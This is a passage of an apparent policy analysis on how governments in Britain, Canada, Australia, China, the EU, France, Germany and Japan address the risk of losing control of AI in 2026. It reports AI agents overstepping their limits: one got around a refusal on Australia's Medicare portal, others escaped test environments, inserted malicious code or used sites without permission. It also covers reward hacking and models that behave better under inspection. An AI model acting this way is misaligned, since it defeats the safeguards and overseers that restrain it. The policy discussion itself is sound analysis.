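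Another objection is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does. Breese describes British legislators as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and addressing present harm. Breese's examples of present harm are a false AI-generated intelligence report that could have led to war, and effects on mental health. The two goals compete for ministers' time and for space in a crowded legislative programme, but they conflict less over remedies, since rules requiring developers to disclose incidents would help with both.

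In the days after Burnham's evidence, Times Radio asked Narayan whether he agreed with an AI expert who said the possibility of human extinction kept her up at night. He answered "I'm incredibly worried about it", according to LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*. He then turned to Britain's dependence on foreign technology companies and said the country could reduce the risks in the long term only if "you build this stuff here, shaped by our values".

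This is hard to reconcile with his claim in the autumn that Britain was protected because nobody could build superintelligence there. He may have meant ordinary AI products in one case and superintelligence in the other. A British developer would at least be subject to British law, and Britain would not lose access to its models because of an order from Washington. But the developer would have the same difficulty as OpenAI or Anthropic in training a model to pursue only what it intended, and its leaders' British values would not remove that difficulty.

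### Canada

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, responded on 9 September to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic over safety fears. He said that there were "real concerns" about AI but that such warnings were not new, and that both regulatory and technical solutions existed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears* (2026). For regulation, he pointed to the government's efforts to introduce measures through privacy legislation.

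Privacy law is poorly suited to the danger Coxon described. It governs what organisations may do with information about people, and an AI agent can escape its developer's control without accessing any of it. The agent in the Medicare case reached only aggregate statistics and internal files. A privacy regulator might become involved if an agent stole medical records, but only after the developer had lost control.

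A week later, at an AI conference in Montreal, someone asked Solomon whether he believed AI posed an existential risk. He did not answer directly. "We take all the risks seriously", he said, and added that Canada had already taken "a lot of action" as models moved towards the frontier. He also called the growing appetite for regulation a "good thing".

The action he cited was mostly funding. Canada's national AI strategy of June 2026, *AI for All*, gave the country's AI Safety Institute C$50 million, which is less than Britain's institute spends in a year, according to Associated Press figures. Solomon also announced that Canada and Germany would together invest up to C$300 million in safe AI developed by LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit organisation. LawZero is trying to build a new kind of AI, called Scientist AI, with reliability as a core capability.

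The LawZero funding is better evidence of Canadian policy than Solomon's evasive answer. Bengio is among the best-known scientists warning about loss of control, and his project aims at the cause of the problem, the difficulty of making an AI system trustworthy. The sum is several times the £27 million that Narayan cited for research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. The project is also long-term and may not succeed. Even if Scientist AI works, it would restrain another company's agents only if that company adopted it or used it to monitor them.

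Prime Minister Mark Carney was more forceful than his minister. According to NDTV, he told a summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen on 18 November that the absence of any global governance of AI was "an enormous risk". He called it an economic risk, a "biohazard risk" and a risk to democracy and human dignity, among other things. He said the heads of frontier AI companies shared this view, and that it was exceptionally rare for an industry's leaders to join such warnings.

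By then Canada had its own reason for concern. Breese lists it with Australia and the United States among the countries with reports of cyberattacks on government bodies by American companies' AI agents. Carney said that countries should "at a minimum" develop ways to monitor AI and share lessons about responding to incidents, and that he had discussed a possible framework with China's president, Xi Jinping. He gave no deadline and offered no money, so it will be hard to hold him to his statement. But these steps are modest enough that governments could begin them before agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

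### Australia

In Australia, Anthony Albanese and his deputy, Richard Marles, were responding to the Medicare breach. Both tried not to overstate its seriousness, but they drew attention to different failures. Marles compared it to climbing a fence, which is about the government's defences and suggests strengthening them. Albanese said the agent had looked for a way around a clear refusal. That is a problem with the agent's behaviour, which repairs to an Australian server won't change. His account is closer to loss of control, because it concerns an AI system that kept going after an obstacle should have stopped it.

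After Albanese disclosed the breach, the government at first dealt mainly with what the agent had reached and why OpenAI had taken so long to report it. By November, two months later, it was planning a safety regulator and had agreed to consider requiring AI companies to report such incidents. Albanese also pressed for an international response after OpenAI's agents turned up on American government sites.

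OpenAI treated the breaches as unsophisticated accidents. It was probably right that the technique was simple, but Albanese's concern doesn't depend on sophistication, because an agent that ignores a refusal is a problem even if it uses a simple trick to do so.

Australia's position rests on firmer evidence than Britain's in one respect. Nobody disputes that an AI agent carried out the Medicare breach without being told to, whereas Burnham relied on a forecast by experts who called themselves highly uncertain. But the Medicare case supports only the narrower conclusion that today's agents can overstep their instructions and go unnoticed for weeks. It can't show whether future systems will improve themselves faster than people can check them.

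### Which danger each leader names

The table compares what the main speakers named as the danger in late 2026 and the most concrete thing each promised.

| Speaker | Main danger named | Most concrete commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Andy Burnham, Britain | AI that improves itself beyond human control; AI-enabled cyberattacks | Cabinet committee under his own chairmanship; £500 million for AI testing, cyber defences and public services |
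| Evan Solomon, Canada | "All the risks" | Up to C$300 million, with Germany, for LawZero |
| Mark Carney, Canada | Economic and biological risk; risk to democracy | International work on monitoring and incidents, with no date or budget |
| Anthony Albanese, Australia | An agent that got around a government website's refusal | A safety regulator |

Of the four, only Burnham made loss of control the centre of a major statement. His words are the easiest to misread as a sign of readiness for it, because most of the practical measures he announced with them deal with cyberattacks. Narayan's public advice that week also focused on cyberattacks. According to The Week, he suggested that people open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience". That would help if an attack took a bank offline, but it has little to do with controlling AI.

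Cyberattacks and loss of control can overlap. IBTimes UK reports that Coxon told BBC Newsnight he expected a "large, large number of hacking incidents" in 2027, some of which could involve AI worms that copy themselves, or agents operating in the wild. A criminal might release such a worm deliberately and then be unable to stop it. Better cyber defences would slow the worm whether or not anyone still controlled it, so leaders who talk only about hacking may still gain some protection against loss of control.

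That protection covers only the government's own networks. It would not have alerted Australia to an agent misbehaving in an OpenAI training run, and it would not help with a model at a company abroad that secretly introduced flaws into its successor. Carney's list has a similar gap. A government could prepare well for an engineered pathogen by screening DNA orders and stockpiling vaccines, and still be unable to learn that a developer had lost control of a model until the damage reached its own territory.

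## How China's official documents treat the risk

Several leading AI developers outside the United States are subject to Chinese law, so Beijing could in principle intervene before a model causes damage. Since 2024, Chinese officials have written about AI escaping human control, but mostly in documents that are not binding on companies.

### Which texts bind and which guide

Communist Party leaders use speeches to tell ministries what to work on, but these speeches don't create legal duties for companies. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership, that China should set up systems for monitoring AI, giving early warning of risks and responding to emergencies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by researchers at Chinese universities, treats this as one of the clearest signs of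 high-level interest. The State Council, China's cabinet, later promised in a white paper "rapid, effective response" to security problems from new technologies such as AI.

The main binding rules are the Interim Measures on generative AI, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued in 2023. Before offering the public a model capable of influencing opinion or mobilising people, a company must register it and pass a security assessment. The company must show, among other things, that the model upholds core socialist values and does not discriminate. In October 2025 lawmakers amended the Cybersecurity Law to include language on monitoring and assessing AI risks. When Zhang and colleagues wrote, the national legislature had not yet passed a law devoted to AI.

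Most of the technical detail comes from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The preface to its draft guide to using AI securely, *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), describes the committee's practice guides as technical documents that publicise standards and offer practical guidance.

Guidance can still become compulsory in practice. TC260's Basic Security Requirements for generative AI are officially a "recommended" standard, but the Interim Measures require an assessment, and the standard contains the concrete criteria for it. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the tests as something a provider must pass before launch.

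| Text | Issued by | Force | Relevance to loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, 2023 | CAC | Binding on public services | Assessment before release, mostly of content |
| National Emergency Response Plan, February 2025 | Party Central Committee and State Council | Directs officials | AI security on a list of areas to monitor |
| Basic Security Requirements, April 2025 | TC260 | Recommended, but the yardstick for assessments | 31 risk categories, including content, discrimination and reliability |
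| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 and 2025 | TC260 and the national computer emergency team | Guidance | Describes AI competing with people for control |
| Emergency guidelines for generative AI, September 2025 | TC260 | Guidance | Steps for detecting and handling incidents |

In a February 2024 draft of the Basic Security Requirements, TC260 told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including AI that copies itself. The standard it finished more than a year later does not require models to be tested for self-replication. Zhang and colleagues cite the draft passage as a precedent for tests they would like regulators to add.

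### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) treats loss of control as a future danger. It describes AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and attempts to "seize control from humans". It classes this as an ethical risk, alongside discrimination and disruption of the social order.

The framework lists technical countermeasures for every risk. The only one for loss of control is that AI systems in government departments, critical infrastructure and other key sectors should have efficient emergency controls. That might help a power company whose AI system malfunctions, but not a developer whose model escapes during training.

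Other parts of the framework are more useful, although TC260 does not link them to loss of control. It asks developers to find reliable alignment methods, test models in sandboxes and be able to return to an earlier version. It also asks service providers to report safety incidents promptly to the authorities. It advises organisations in key sectors to avoid relying completely on AI for decisions and to be able to switch quickly to people or traditional methods after an accident, which is a sensible precaution against gradual dependence.

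TC260 released version 2.0 in September 2025. According to *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, the new version kept most of the scenario but added that AI might make sudden, unexpected "leaps" in intelligence. In a larger change, it made preventing loss of control one of the framework's governing principles. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the new approach a "major leap" because it now aimed to keep technology under human control as well as to prevent individual risks.

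The revised framework's new appendix on trustworthy AI begins by calling on developers to build in human control at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. For extreme situations, TC260 suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control", according to Sheehan and Singer (2025) in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that the revision contains more than 30 safety measures covering research, deployment, operation and use.

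An emergency stop works only if someone knows when to use it, and OpenAI did not know in the Medicare case. Developers also cannot switch off copies of a model that others have downloaded, and Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models. TC260 discussed open models in version 2.0 and called for stronger assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another, but Sheehan and Singer found this countermeasure unsatisfying.

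The references to self-awareness may also lead readers to look for the wrong evidence. The agent in the Medicare case gave no sign of being conscious. An official who waits for signs of self-awareness could dismiss many such incidents as ordinary software faults.

TC260 also introduced five levels of risk in version 2.0, from low to extremely serious. The level depends on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European project that follows Chinese standards. These criteria suit products better than research. A very capable model that only its developer uses would score low on how widely it is used, even though Britain's AISI is most worried about models doing research inside companies. The model's overall level would depend on how regulators weigh the three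 factors.

Version 3.0 followed in September 2026, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety. A new version has appeared every September since 2024, which is some evidence of sustained attention.

### AI in the national emergency system

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security as an area for "mass monitoring and prevention". Zhang and colleagues conclude that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes, which the researchers define as events with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. The dollar threshold is close to where Stix and colleagues place the start of bounded loss of control.

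The list is fairly weak evidence for that conclusion. It covers what officials should watch, not how bad an incident might be, and most data security failures cause no deaths. Planners concerned only with fraud and deepfakes could have written the same list. The plan shows that China's emergency planning covers AI, but not that the planners have prepared for an AI system that people cannot stop.

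China's Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases:

- **Prevention and preparedness**: reducing the risk and planning the response.
- **Monitoring and early warning**: noticing an emergency as early as possible.
- **Response and rescue**: containing it and limiting the harm.
- **Recovery and reconstruction**: repairing the damage and learning from it.

TC260's emergency guidelines apply these phases to generative AI. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automated, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. This advice is useful, since even AISI began to introduce such monitoring only after its tests went wrong in July 2026.

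Zhang and colleagues do not name a single authority that would take charge of an AI emergency. The best indication of who might act comes from early 2026, when the open-source agent OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. In February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that the agent could carry out unauthorised operations. In March the national computer emergency team, CNCERT, which works under the CAC, warned that OpenClaw might misunderstand its user and delete emails or important production data. Central regulators restricted the agent at state-owned companies and government agencies, and a state-backed industry alliance advised organisations to shut down abnormal behaviour as soon as they found it.

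The response to OpenClaw was fast, but it dealt with a mild form of the problem. It was also easy to coordinate, because all the bodies involved could give much the same advice and the state was mostly restricting software in its own offices. If an agent were copying itself between private data centres, somebody would have to order several cloud companies to cut off its computing power, perhaps within hours, and the OpenClaw episode does not show who would give that order.

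Zhang and colleagues find that China's rules focus on the point when a model reaches the market, and mainly address harmful content and security flaws. Measures to reduce catastrophic risk during research and development remain underdeveloped. The researchers mainly recommend frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits in advance to particular safeguards if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. For example, a company could promise to keep any model that can copy itself in tests off the internet until outside experts have approved the restrictions on it.

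They want regulators to register a model only if its developer has such a policy and the model has passed tests for dangerous capabilities. They also suggest that the authorities work with computing providers to look for signs of AI replicating itself, and that companies and agencies rehearse their response. They concede that much would depend on how good the tests are and whether companies keep their promises.

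Registration also comes too late to prevent a break-in during training, like the one in Australia. Zhang and colleagues' proposal would partly close this gap, because each policy would have to cover capabilities beyond those of the model under review. But a company that did not plan to release its most capable model might never have to submit a policy for it.

### What Chinese officials said in 2026

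The year's statements mostly linked safety to growth. In January CAICT, a government-affiliated research institute, wrote in the foreword to its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) that the AI industry could develop sustainably only if safety was built into its expansion. CAICT also acknowledged that AI was becoming harder to test and that traditional management methods did not suit it well.

Concordia AI reports that in July Xi attended China's largest AI conference, in Shanghai, for the first time. The state planning commission and other departments published an action plan on international AI cooperation there, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from the national research centre 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心. One of the plan's eight actions is cooperation on safety governance. The others include better data, affordable computing power, open-source software and wider use of AI.

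China's AI regulator addressed the risk more directly in the weeks before the September talks at which the United States and China agreed to set up an AI incident channel. Concordia AI reported on 10 September that the regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and to the combination of AI and biology.

Xi's emphasis was different on 18 November, when he opened a business summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen. He called for deeper cooperation on AI and for turning innovation into "growth momentum", according to The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI*. Neither that report nor Gulf News' *Chinese President calls for stronger AI cooperation at APEC CEO Summit 2026* (2026) quotes him on losing control of AI. Canada's Mark Carney was much blunter about the risks at the same gathering.

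The setting may explain some of the difference. Xi was hosting more than 2,000 business executives and officials, and the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China that week. His speech shows what he wanted to promote to investors and neighbouring governments, but it is poor evidence of how worried he is.

### Who tests the models and what developers publish

China has several testing bodies, but none has the role that AISI has in Britain. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit institute, has a set of tests for frontier risks. In July 2025 it published a risk management framework with Concordia AI that covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. In the framework, a "yellow line" is an early warning, after which a developer should add protection and oversight before continuing. A "red line" marks an unacceptable risk and can lead to limits on further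 development or release.

CAICT also tests models, and in a November 2025 report it rated two of 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen as high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get the models to write complete attack code. That is a test for misuse, so a good result would not show that a model stays within its instructions.

Concordia AI, which runs its own monitoring platform, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, its risk indices had risen severalfold. Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind the American one.

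Chinese developers have promised more safety work than they have published. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed commitments to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards, including for alignment. A July 2025 revision added a section on frontier risks, and CAICT said it would follow up with disclosure and testing, according to *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The passage on frontier risks quoted by Zhang and colleagues is about people abusing AI, not AI escaping control.

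Three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. By the time of the study, they were among the eight of twenty companies that had made the promise and not kept it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve published policies, including one each from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, but none from China. In a survey of 13 Chinese developers, Concordia AI found that only three had published the results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking skills but did not publish the results.

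Some Chinese AI companies showed signs of change in autumn 2026. Concordia AI's newsletter reported that the developer of GLM-5.3 had released the model in stages, that Kimi's developer had restricted its use for cyberattacks, and that ByteDance had created a safety department. It also described DeepSeek's work on reward hacking, in which an agent earns its training reward in a way nobody intended. Of these efforts, DeepSeek's is the most closely related to the problem behind the Medicare breach. However, the companies have not published commitments to continue any of these practices.

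### Control of AI and control of information

Some observers think Beijing takes loss of control seriously and could act on it faster than most governments. Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that version 2.0 of the framework had brought existential risks into policy considerations. The framework seems to be aimed mainly at a Chinese audience. Sheehan and Singer point out that officials launched it during a domestic cybersecurity week and took a different AI initiative to the United Nations. Alibaba and Huawei helped write the framework, so some of the companies that would have to apply its measures already know them well.

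TC260 has moved quickly. It published a draft plan for technical standards four months after the first framework, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by the following autumn. Ten days after releasing version 2.0 of the framework, it invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks.

Others think "control" in these documents mostly means control of information and social order. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an official who promises AI *anquan* may mean protection from uncontrolled models, leaked data or forbidden opinions. TC260's first framework lists foreign export restrictions and "cognitive warfare" among AI's safety risks. Sheehan and Singer conclude that control of politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, and that Beijing gives more weight to development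 than to risk.

Enforcement fits this view. *人工智能月刊* (2026), the June digest of the Chinese law firm 植德律师事务所, reports police cases involving people who used AI to spread rumours and someone who made a fake interview with a police officer to attract customers. Even in the OpenClaw episode, regulators cited data security as the reason for the restrictions.

China can turn a concern about AI into law quickly, but it has not yet done so with the risk of AI seizing control from people. In September 2025, TC260 warned in version 2.0 that people could become emotionally dependent on humanlike AI, and binding rules on humanlike AI services took effect ten months later, in July 2026. TC260 had described AI seizing control a year before that warning, but Zhang and colleagues found no binding requirement to test for it.

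The Chinese Communist Party's desire to control what citizens read also gives it a reason to fear AI that nobody can direct. Sheehan and Singer note that AI beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control. Regulators who can refuse to register a model over its political answers could also refuse one that copies itself. The evidence suggests that the concern about loss of control is genuine but has a lower priority than controlling content and promoting growth. If China required models to pass tests for self-replication before registration, that would be good evidence that this had changed.

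### What outsiders cannot check

Foreign governments can read China's rules more easily than they can see how officials apply them. No public record shows whether the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has ever refused a model because it might escape control, or whether anyone has rehearsed a response to an AI emergency. Foreign governments also cannot tell how Chinese companies use their most capable models internally, or what DeepSeek's unpublished tests found.

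The confirmed break-ins by AI agents in 2026 involved OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Chinese agents may have behaved better or had less internet access during training. Chinese companies may also have had similar incidents and told only their regulator, or nobody.

Outsiders can at least test the many Chinese models that anyone can download, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. These tests can show how a finished model behaves, but not what it did on the internet during training or whether its developer was monitoring it.

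## What leaders in the European Union, the rest of Asia and developing countries have said

Most countries have neither AI developers comparable to China's nor the early access to unreleased models that Britain has. France is a partial exception because the Paris company Mistral AI builds its own large models, but European leaders still describe their countries as dependent on foreign technology. In the second half of 2026, leaders in Brussels, Paris, Berlin and Tokyo acknowledged concern that people could lose control of AI, often while arguing for something else, such as cyber defence, investment or child protection.

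### The European Commission and the Dublin summit

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology and security, told a Finnish broadcaster on 25 August that the EU sees people losing control of AI as one of the most serious security risks, according to *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control* (Cakirtekin, 2026). "I wouldn't say I'm afraid of it", she added. She said the EU had taken the risk into account and pointed to its AI Act, which requires providers to keep assessing risks and maintain safety mechanisms.

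When she spoke, OpenAI already knew that its agent had broken into Australia's Medicare portal but had not yet told Australia. A government that relies on providers' own assessments gains little from a developer's monitoring if the developer does not share the results.

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called for frontier development to slow down in her annual address to the European Parliament on 16 September. According to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026), her first reason was that adversaries would soon have models that could hack "on a level we never thought possible", and her second was the danger of AI that improves itself. She treated cases of agents escaping their test environments or inserting malicious code as an early sign of worse to come.

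Her proposals were much milder than her warning and would not restrain a company that wanted to continue. She would invite the leading companies to discuss how the EU could support their own efforts to slow down, and the EU would work with Canada, Britain and others on testing models and early warning.

Von der Leyen spent much of the same passage on bringing AI into factories, hospitals, farms and power grids. She argued that Europe could gain an advantage by using AI even if others built the leading models. Slower research and faster adoption are compatible up to a point, because a hospital that installs a well-tested system for reading scans does little to bring self-improving AI closer. But the hospital's payments may help to fund the next model, and a loss of control could do more damage if a ministry has given an AI agent access to its systems.

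Leaders of the 27 EU member states held their first summit on AI in Dublin on 13 November. They called for faster adoption while continuing to contain the risks, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026). Von der Leyen said that "technological sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign suppliers, would take at least €500 billion of investment. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports that about €30 billion is for seven very large AI computing centres.

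That sum is a poor measure of how the EU ranks safety, because data centres cost far more than tests. The summit's background note is a better guide. InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026) reports that the note covers dependence on outside suppliers for computing power, advanced models, chips, cloud services and software. The note also lists security and rights concerns, including disinformation, foreign interference in elections, privacy, discrimination and cyber risks to critical infrastructure. The leaders also discussed international cooperation on the safety of advanced systems, which is the item where loss of control fits best.

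Estonia and Finland made the most practical proposal for dealing with an escaped agent, asking the EU to set up a joint arrangement for responding to serious AI incidents. Responders could start work before anyone knew whether a criminal was directing the agent, which matters because the victim often can't tell.

Von der Leyen later told a conference on AI adoption that Europe's biggest obstacle would be how its societies adapt, rather than the technology. According to Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen* (2026), she also said that people must keep control, alongside remarks about new skills for workers and a fair spread of the benefits. In that context, "control" probably means that society decides how to use AI, which would not ensure that a country could stop an AI agent.

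### France

France arranged a UN Security Council briefing on 23 September, where the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and a co-founder of Hugging Face warned that AI systems could escape their makers' control. Bénin Web TV's *À l’ONU, OpenAI et Anthropic alertent sur une IA* notes that the briefing involved no vote or resolution. On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 heads of government, company leaders and researchers, in Paris and online.

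Macron was less specific than his guests about what might go wrong. In a post afterwards, he wrote that the rapid progress of AI brought real risks to collective security, and that everyone had made commitments on three priorities: independent public assessment of the most advanced models, sharing alerts after serious incidents, and making developers accountable. NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) reproduces the post.

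In an interview with the newspaper Les Échos at about the same time, Macron divided the dangers of AI into those to children, democratic security and national security. Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026) reports that his firmest demand was to ban uses of AI that put children at risk. An escaped agent could fall under national security, but he did not list it separately.

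The meeting's joint declaration went further on this point than Macron's summary. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its supporters to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the evaluations should cover loss of control as well as misuse, and developers should provide ways to interrupt their models.

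A few days later, Macron himself called the growing concern about people losing control of AI well founded, according to Focus's *ИИ нужно проверять, как игрушки* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on clips from a video address. He proposed that models pass an audit and certification before release, roughly as toys do.

The comparison with toys is easy to grasp but leaves out the hardest part, which is that a model, unlike a toy, may detect an inspection and behave better during it. A model can also cause trouble abroad while it is still being developed, as OpenAI's did in Australia.

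In Dublin, four days after his safety meeting, Macron urged Europe to invest more and decide faster. He also wanted public bodies to support European companies by giving them their first big contracts. He evidently sees no contradiction between this and his concern for safety, and there may be none if the money comes with safety checks. But a government that buys from a national company and promotes it will still find it harder to hold back that company's model.

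### Germany

In mid-September, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for a slower pace of AI development, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, warned about AI agents that escape a protected environment, or suddenly begin to cooperate and act on their own. He said people do not yet have the technical means to control such agents properly, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Digitalminister Wildberger fordert Regulierung für KI*. Germany's National Security Council, which Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs, discussed the security aspects of AI that week.

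Wildberger considered misuse at least as serious a risk as AI agents acting on their own. He counted the technology falling into the wrong hands among the greatest risks, and said the outcome ultimately depended on what people did with the machines. That is hard to reconcile with his remark about agents, which concerned actions nobody had told them to take.

Wildberger called for a global supervisory body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The new body would need its own technical skills to keep up with developers. The IAEA's approach has limits for AI, because inspectors can weigh and seal uranium, but anyone with access to an AI model's weights can copy them. An AI inspectorate would probably have to monitor the large data centres that train and run the models, and would need American and Chinese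 consent to enter most of them. Wildberger thought that only an agreement between the United States and China could solve the problem.

By early November his emphasis had shifted. Opening the government's digital summit in Berlin, he said that he took the risks seriously but that the greatest one was moving too slowly and deciding nothing, because Germany would then become more dependent and miss out on growth. Deutschlandfunk's *Digitalgipfel der Bundesregierung* (2026) reports both remarks. The shift may partly reflect his audience of more than 1,000 guests, which included technology companies. But whatever he meant, he gave his officials a ranking that put slowness above the other risks.

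At the same summit, Merz said many people in the industry fear "uncontrollable risks". ABC Color's *Merz defiende como una necesidad la soberanía europea* (2026) reports that he himself warned of massive damage from people using AI wrongly or for bad purposes. In response, he called for digital sovereignty, saying Europe should sharply reduce its dependence on certain suppliers now and research future models. He also agreed with Pope Leo XIV, who had written an encyclical on AI, that humans must keep setting the limits and rules.

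Shortly before Wildberger's September interview, the German government launched an AI security institute, based on Britain's, to analyse AI models and advise ministers. This is better evidence that the government takes the risk seriously than what either man said, though the institute is still unproven.

### Japan

Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, used the term "loss of control" in her account of Macron's meeting, which ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026) reproduces. She described loss of control and misuse in cyberattacks as new security challenges from frontier AI, and said that their effects cross borders and require countries to work together.

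Japan did not join the Paris declaration, which asks developers to test for the risk, although Takaichi had named that risk more directly than any other leader at the meeting. She said that there could be various approaches to safety, including to supervision, and that countries should discuss how to reconcile safety with innovation. Minoru Kihara, the chief cabinet secretary, told reporters the next day that Japan was still considering its response and should not prejudge any particular approach. Japan's absence does not necessarily mean that Takaichi was insincere, because the country was already reviewing its own AI law and Kihara said that the French invitation had arrived only late the previous week, according to Jiji Press's *高市首相、ＡＩ対応で国際連携呼び掛け* (2026).

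At home Takaichi mostly talks about AI as a source of growth and power. In December 2025 she said that "AI will dictate our national power" and announced more than 1 trillion yen for AI and plans for an international summit on subjects such as its risks (Jiji Press's *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan* (2025)). On 1 October 2026, months after the Hugging Face attack, she promised a plan by the end of the year for spreading the use of AI, which her government calls an "accelerator" of growth (Jiji Press's *高市首相、ＡＩ普及「年内に行動計画」* (2026)).

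### How the four compare

| Government | Clearest reference to loss of control | What its leaders gave as much weight or more |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | One of the most serious security risks (Virkkunen, August) | Hacking by adversaries; investment and adoption |
| France | A well-founded concern (Macron, November) | Children, democracy and national security; European companies |
| Germany | Agents that people can't yet properly control (Wildberger, September) | Misuse; dependence on foreign suppliers |
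| Japan | A new security challenge (Takaichi, November) | Growth and national power |

As with Burnham's cyber measures, a leader's choice of subject reflects what the government can decide as well as what worries it.

The four are also a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. All of them govern rich economies that hope to build competitive AI of their own, and a government in India, Brazil or Kenya may weigh access, jobs and safety differently. Bahrain and Sierra Leone had representatives at Macron's meeting, according to cash.ch's *KI-Risiken*. Their attendance shows some interest in the subject, but not how much priority either government gives it.

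### Present harms and uncertain ones

One argument for giving loss of control a lower priority is that there is better evidence about other harms. Fraud, deepfakes and harm to children are happening now, and a minister can count the victims and see within a year whether a measure helped. Nobody knows how likely a serious loss of control is. The directors of Britain's institute say they are highly uncertain, and the known cases of 2026 did little damage. Lack of access to useful AI may also be harming poor countries now, for example if a clinic has no specialist and a diagnostic model could do part of the job.

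No expert can tell a finance minister whether the annual chance of a loss-of-control incident is 1% or 2%, yet that difference could determine whether it is a bigger problem than AI-enabled fraud. Suppose, for illustration, that fraud costs a country $500 million a year and that an incident would cost it $30 billion, the least costly of the scenarios that Stix and colleagues could price. At 1%, the expected loss from an incident is $300 million a year, less than the loss from fraud. At 2%, it is $600 million, which is more.

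A government can act before settling that, because it needs to know only what additional spending would achieve. Suppose an emergency team costs $2 million a year and would reduce the damage from such an incident by 1%, or $300 million. The team pays for itself if the annual chance of an incident is above about 0.7%. A small country that would bear only a tenth of the damage would save $30 million, so the team is worth having only if the chance is above about 7%, which is much harder to argue. But if ten such countries share one team, each pays $200,000 and the threshold falls back to 0.7%. This is a good argument for the arrangement Estonia and Finland want.

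The uncertainty is therefore a good reason to refuse very expensive precautions, but a weak reason to do nothing, because many cheap precautions also help with harms that nobody disputes. For example, a health ministry that repairs its servers and keeps good logs is also safer from criminals.

### Countries without frontier developers

A second reason for giving the risk less weight is that most countries can do little about its cause. Wildberger admitted that Europe does not sufficiently master the decisive stages of AI production. Small countries have even less influence, because they lack the EU's large market to bargain with. If one demanded safety tests, it might lose access to the product while the company went on training the same model elsewhere. Its few specialists could have spent that time protecting hospital records. On this view, most countries should leave frontier safety to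 the United States and China.

The argument is strong as far as training is concerned. No law in Sierra Leone will change how an American company rewards its agents.

AI agents can cause damage in countries that have no frontier developer. Australia has none, but OpenAI's agents got into its systems because they were looking for Australian statistics. Agents go wherever the information is, so any country with a public website can be next. Bénin Web TV reports that researchers also found OpenAI's agents had used ten other sites without permission during the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

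Suppose an AI agent researching malaria drug prices broke into an outdated health portal in a country with no AI industry. The health ministry would need logs that recorded the intrusion, someone with authority to disconnect the server, and a contact at the developer who would answer. It could prepare all of this without a domestic frontier developer. These preparations would help much less against a highly capable system that spread through many countries at once, but they would at least let the government notice it and protect what it could.

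Victims can also have some influence on developers. After the Medicare breach, OpenAI apologised and began telling Australia about intrusions sooner. But Australia is a wealthy customer with a large press. Poorer countries might wait longer for an answer, which is a reason for them to make their demands together.

### Whether safety rules would protect the leaders

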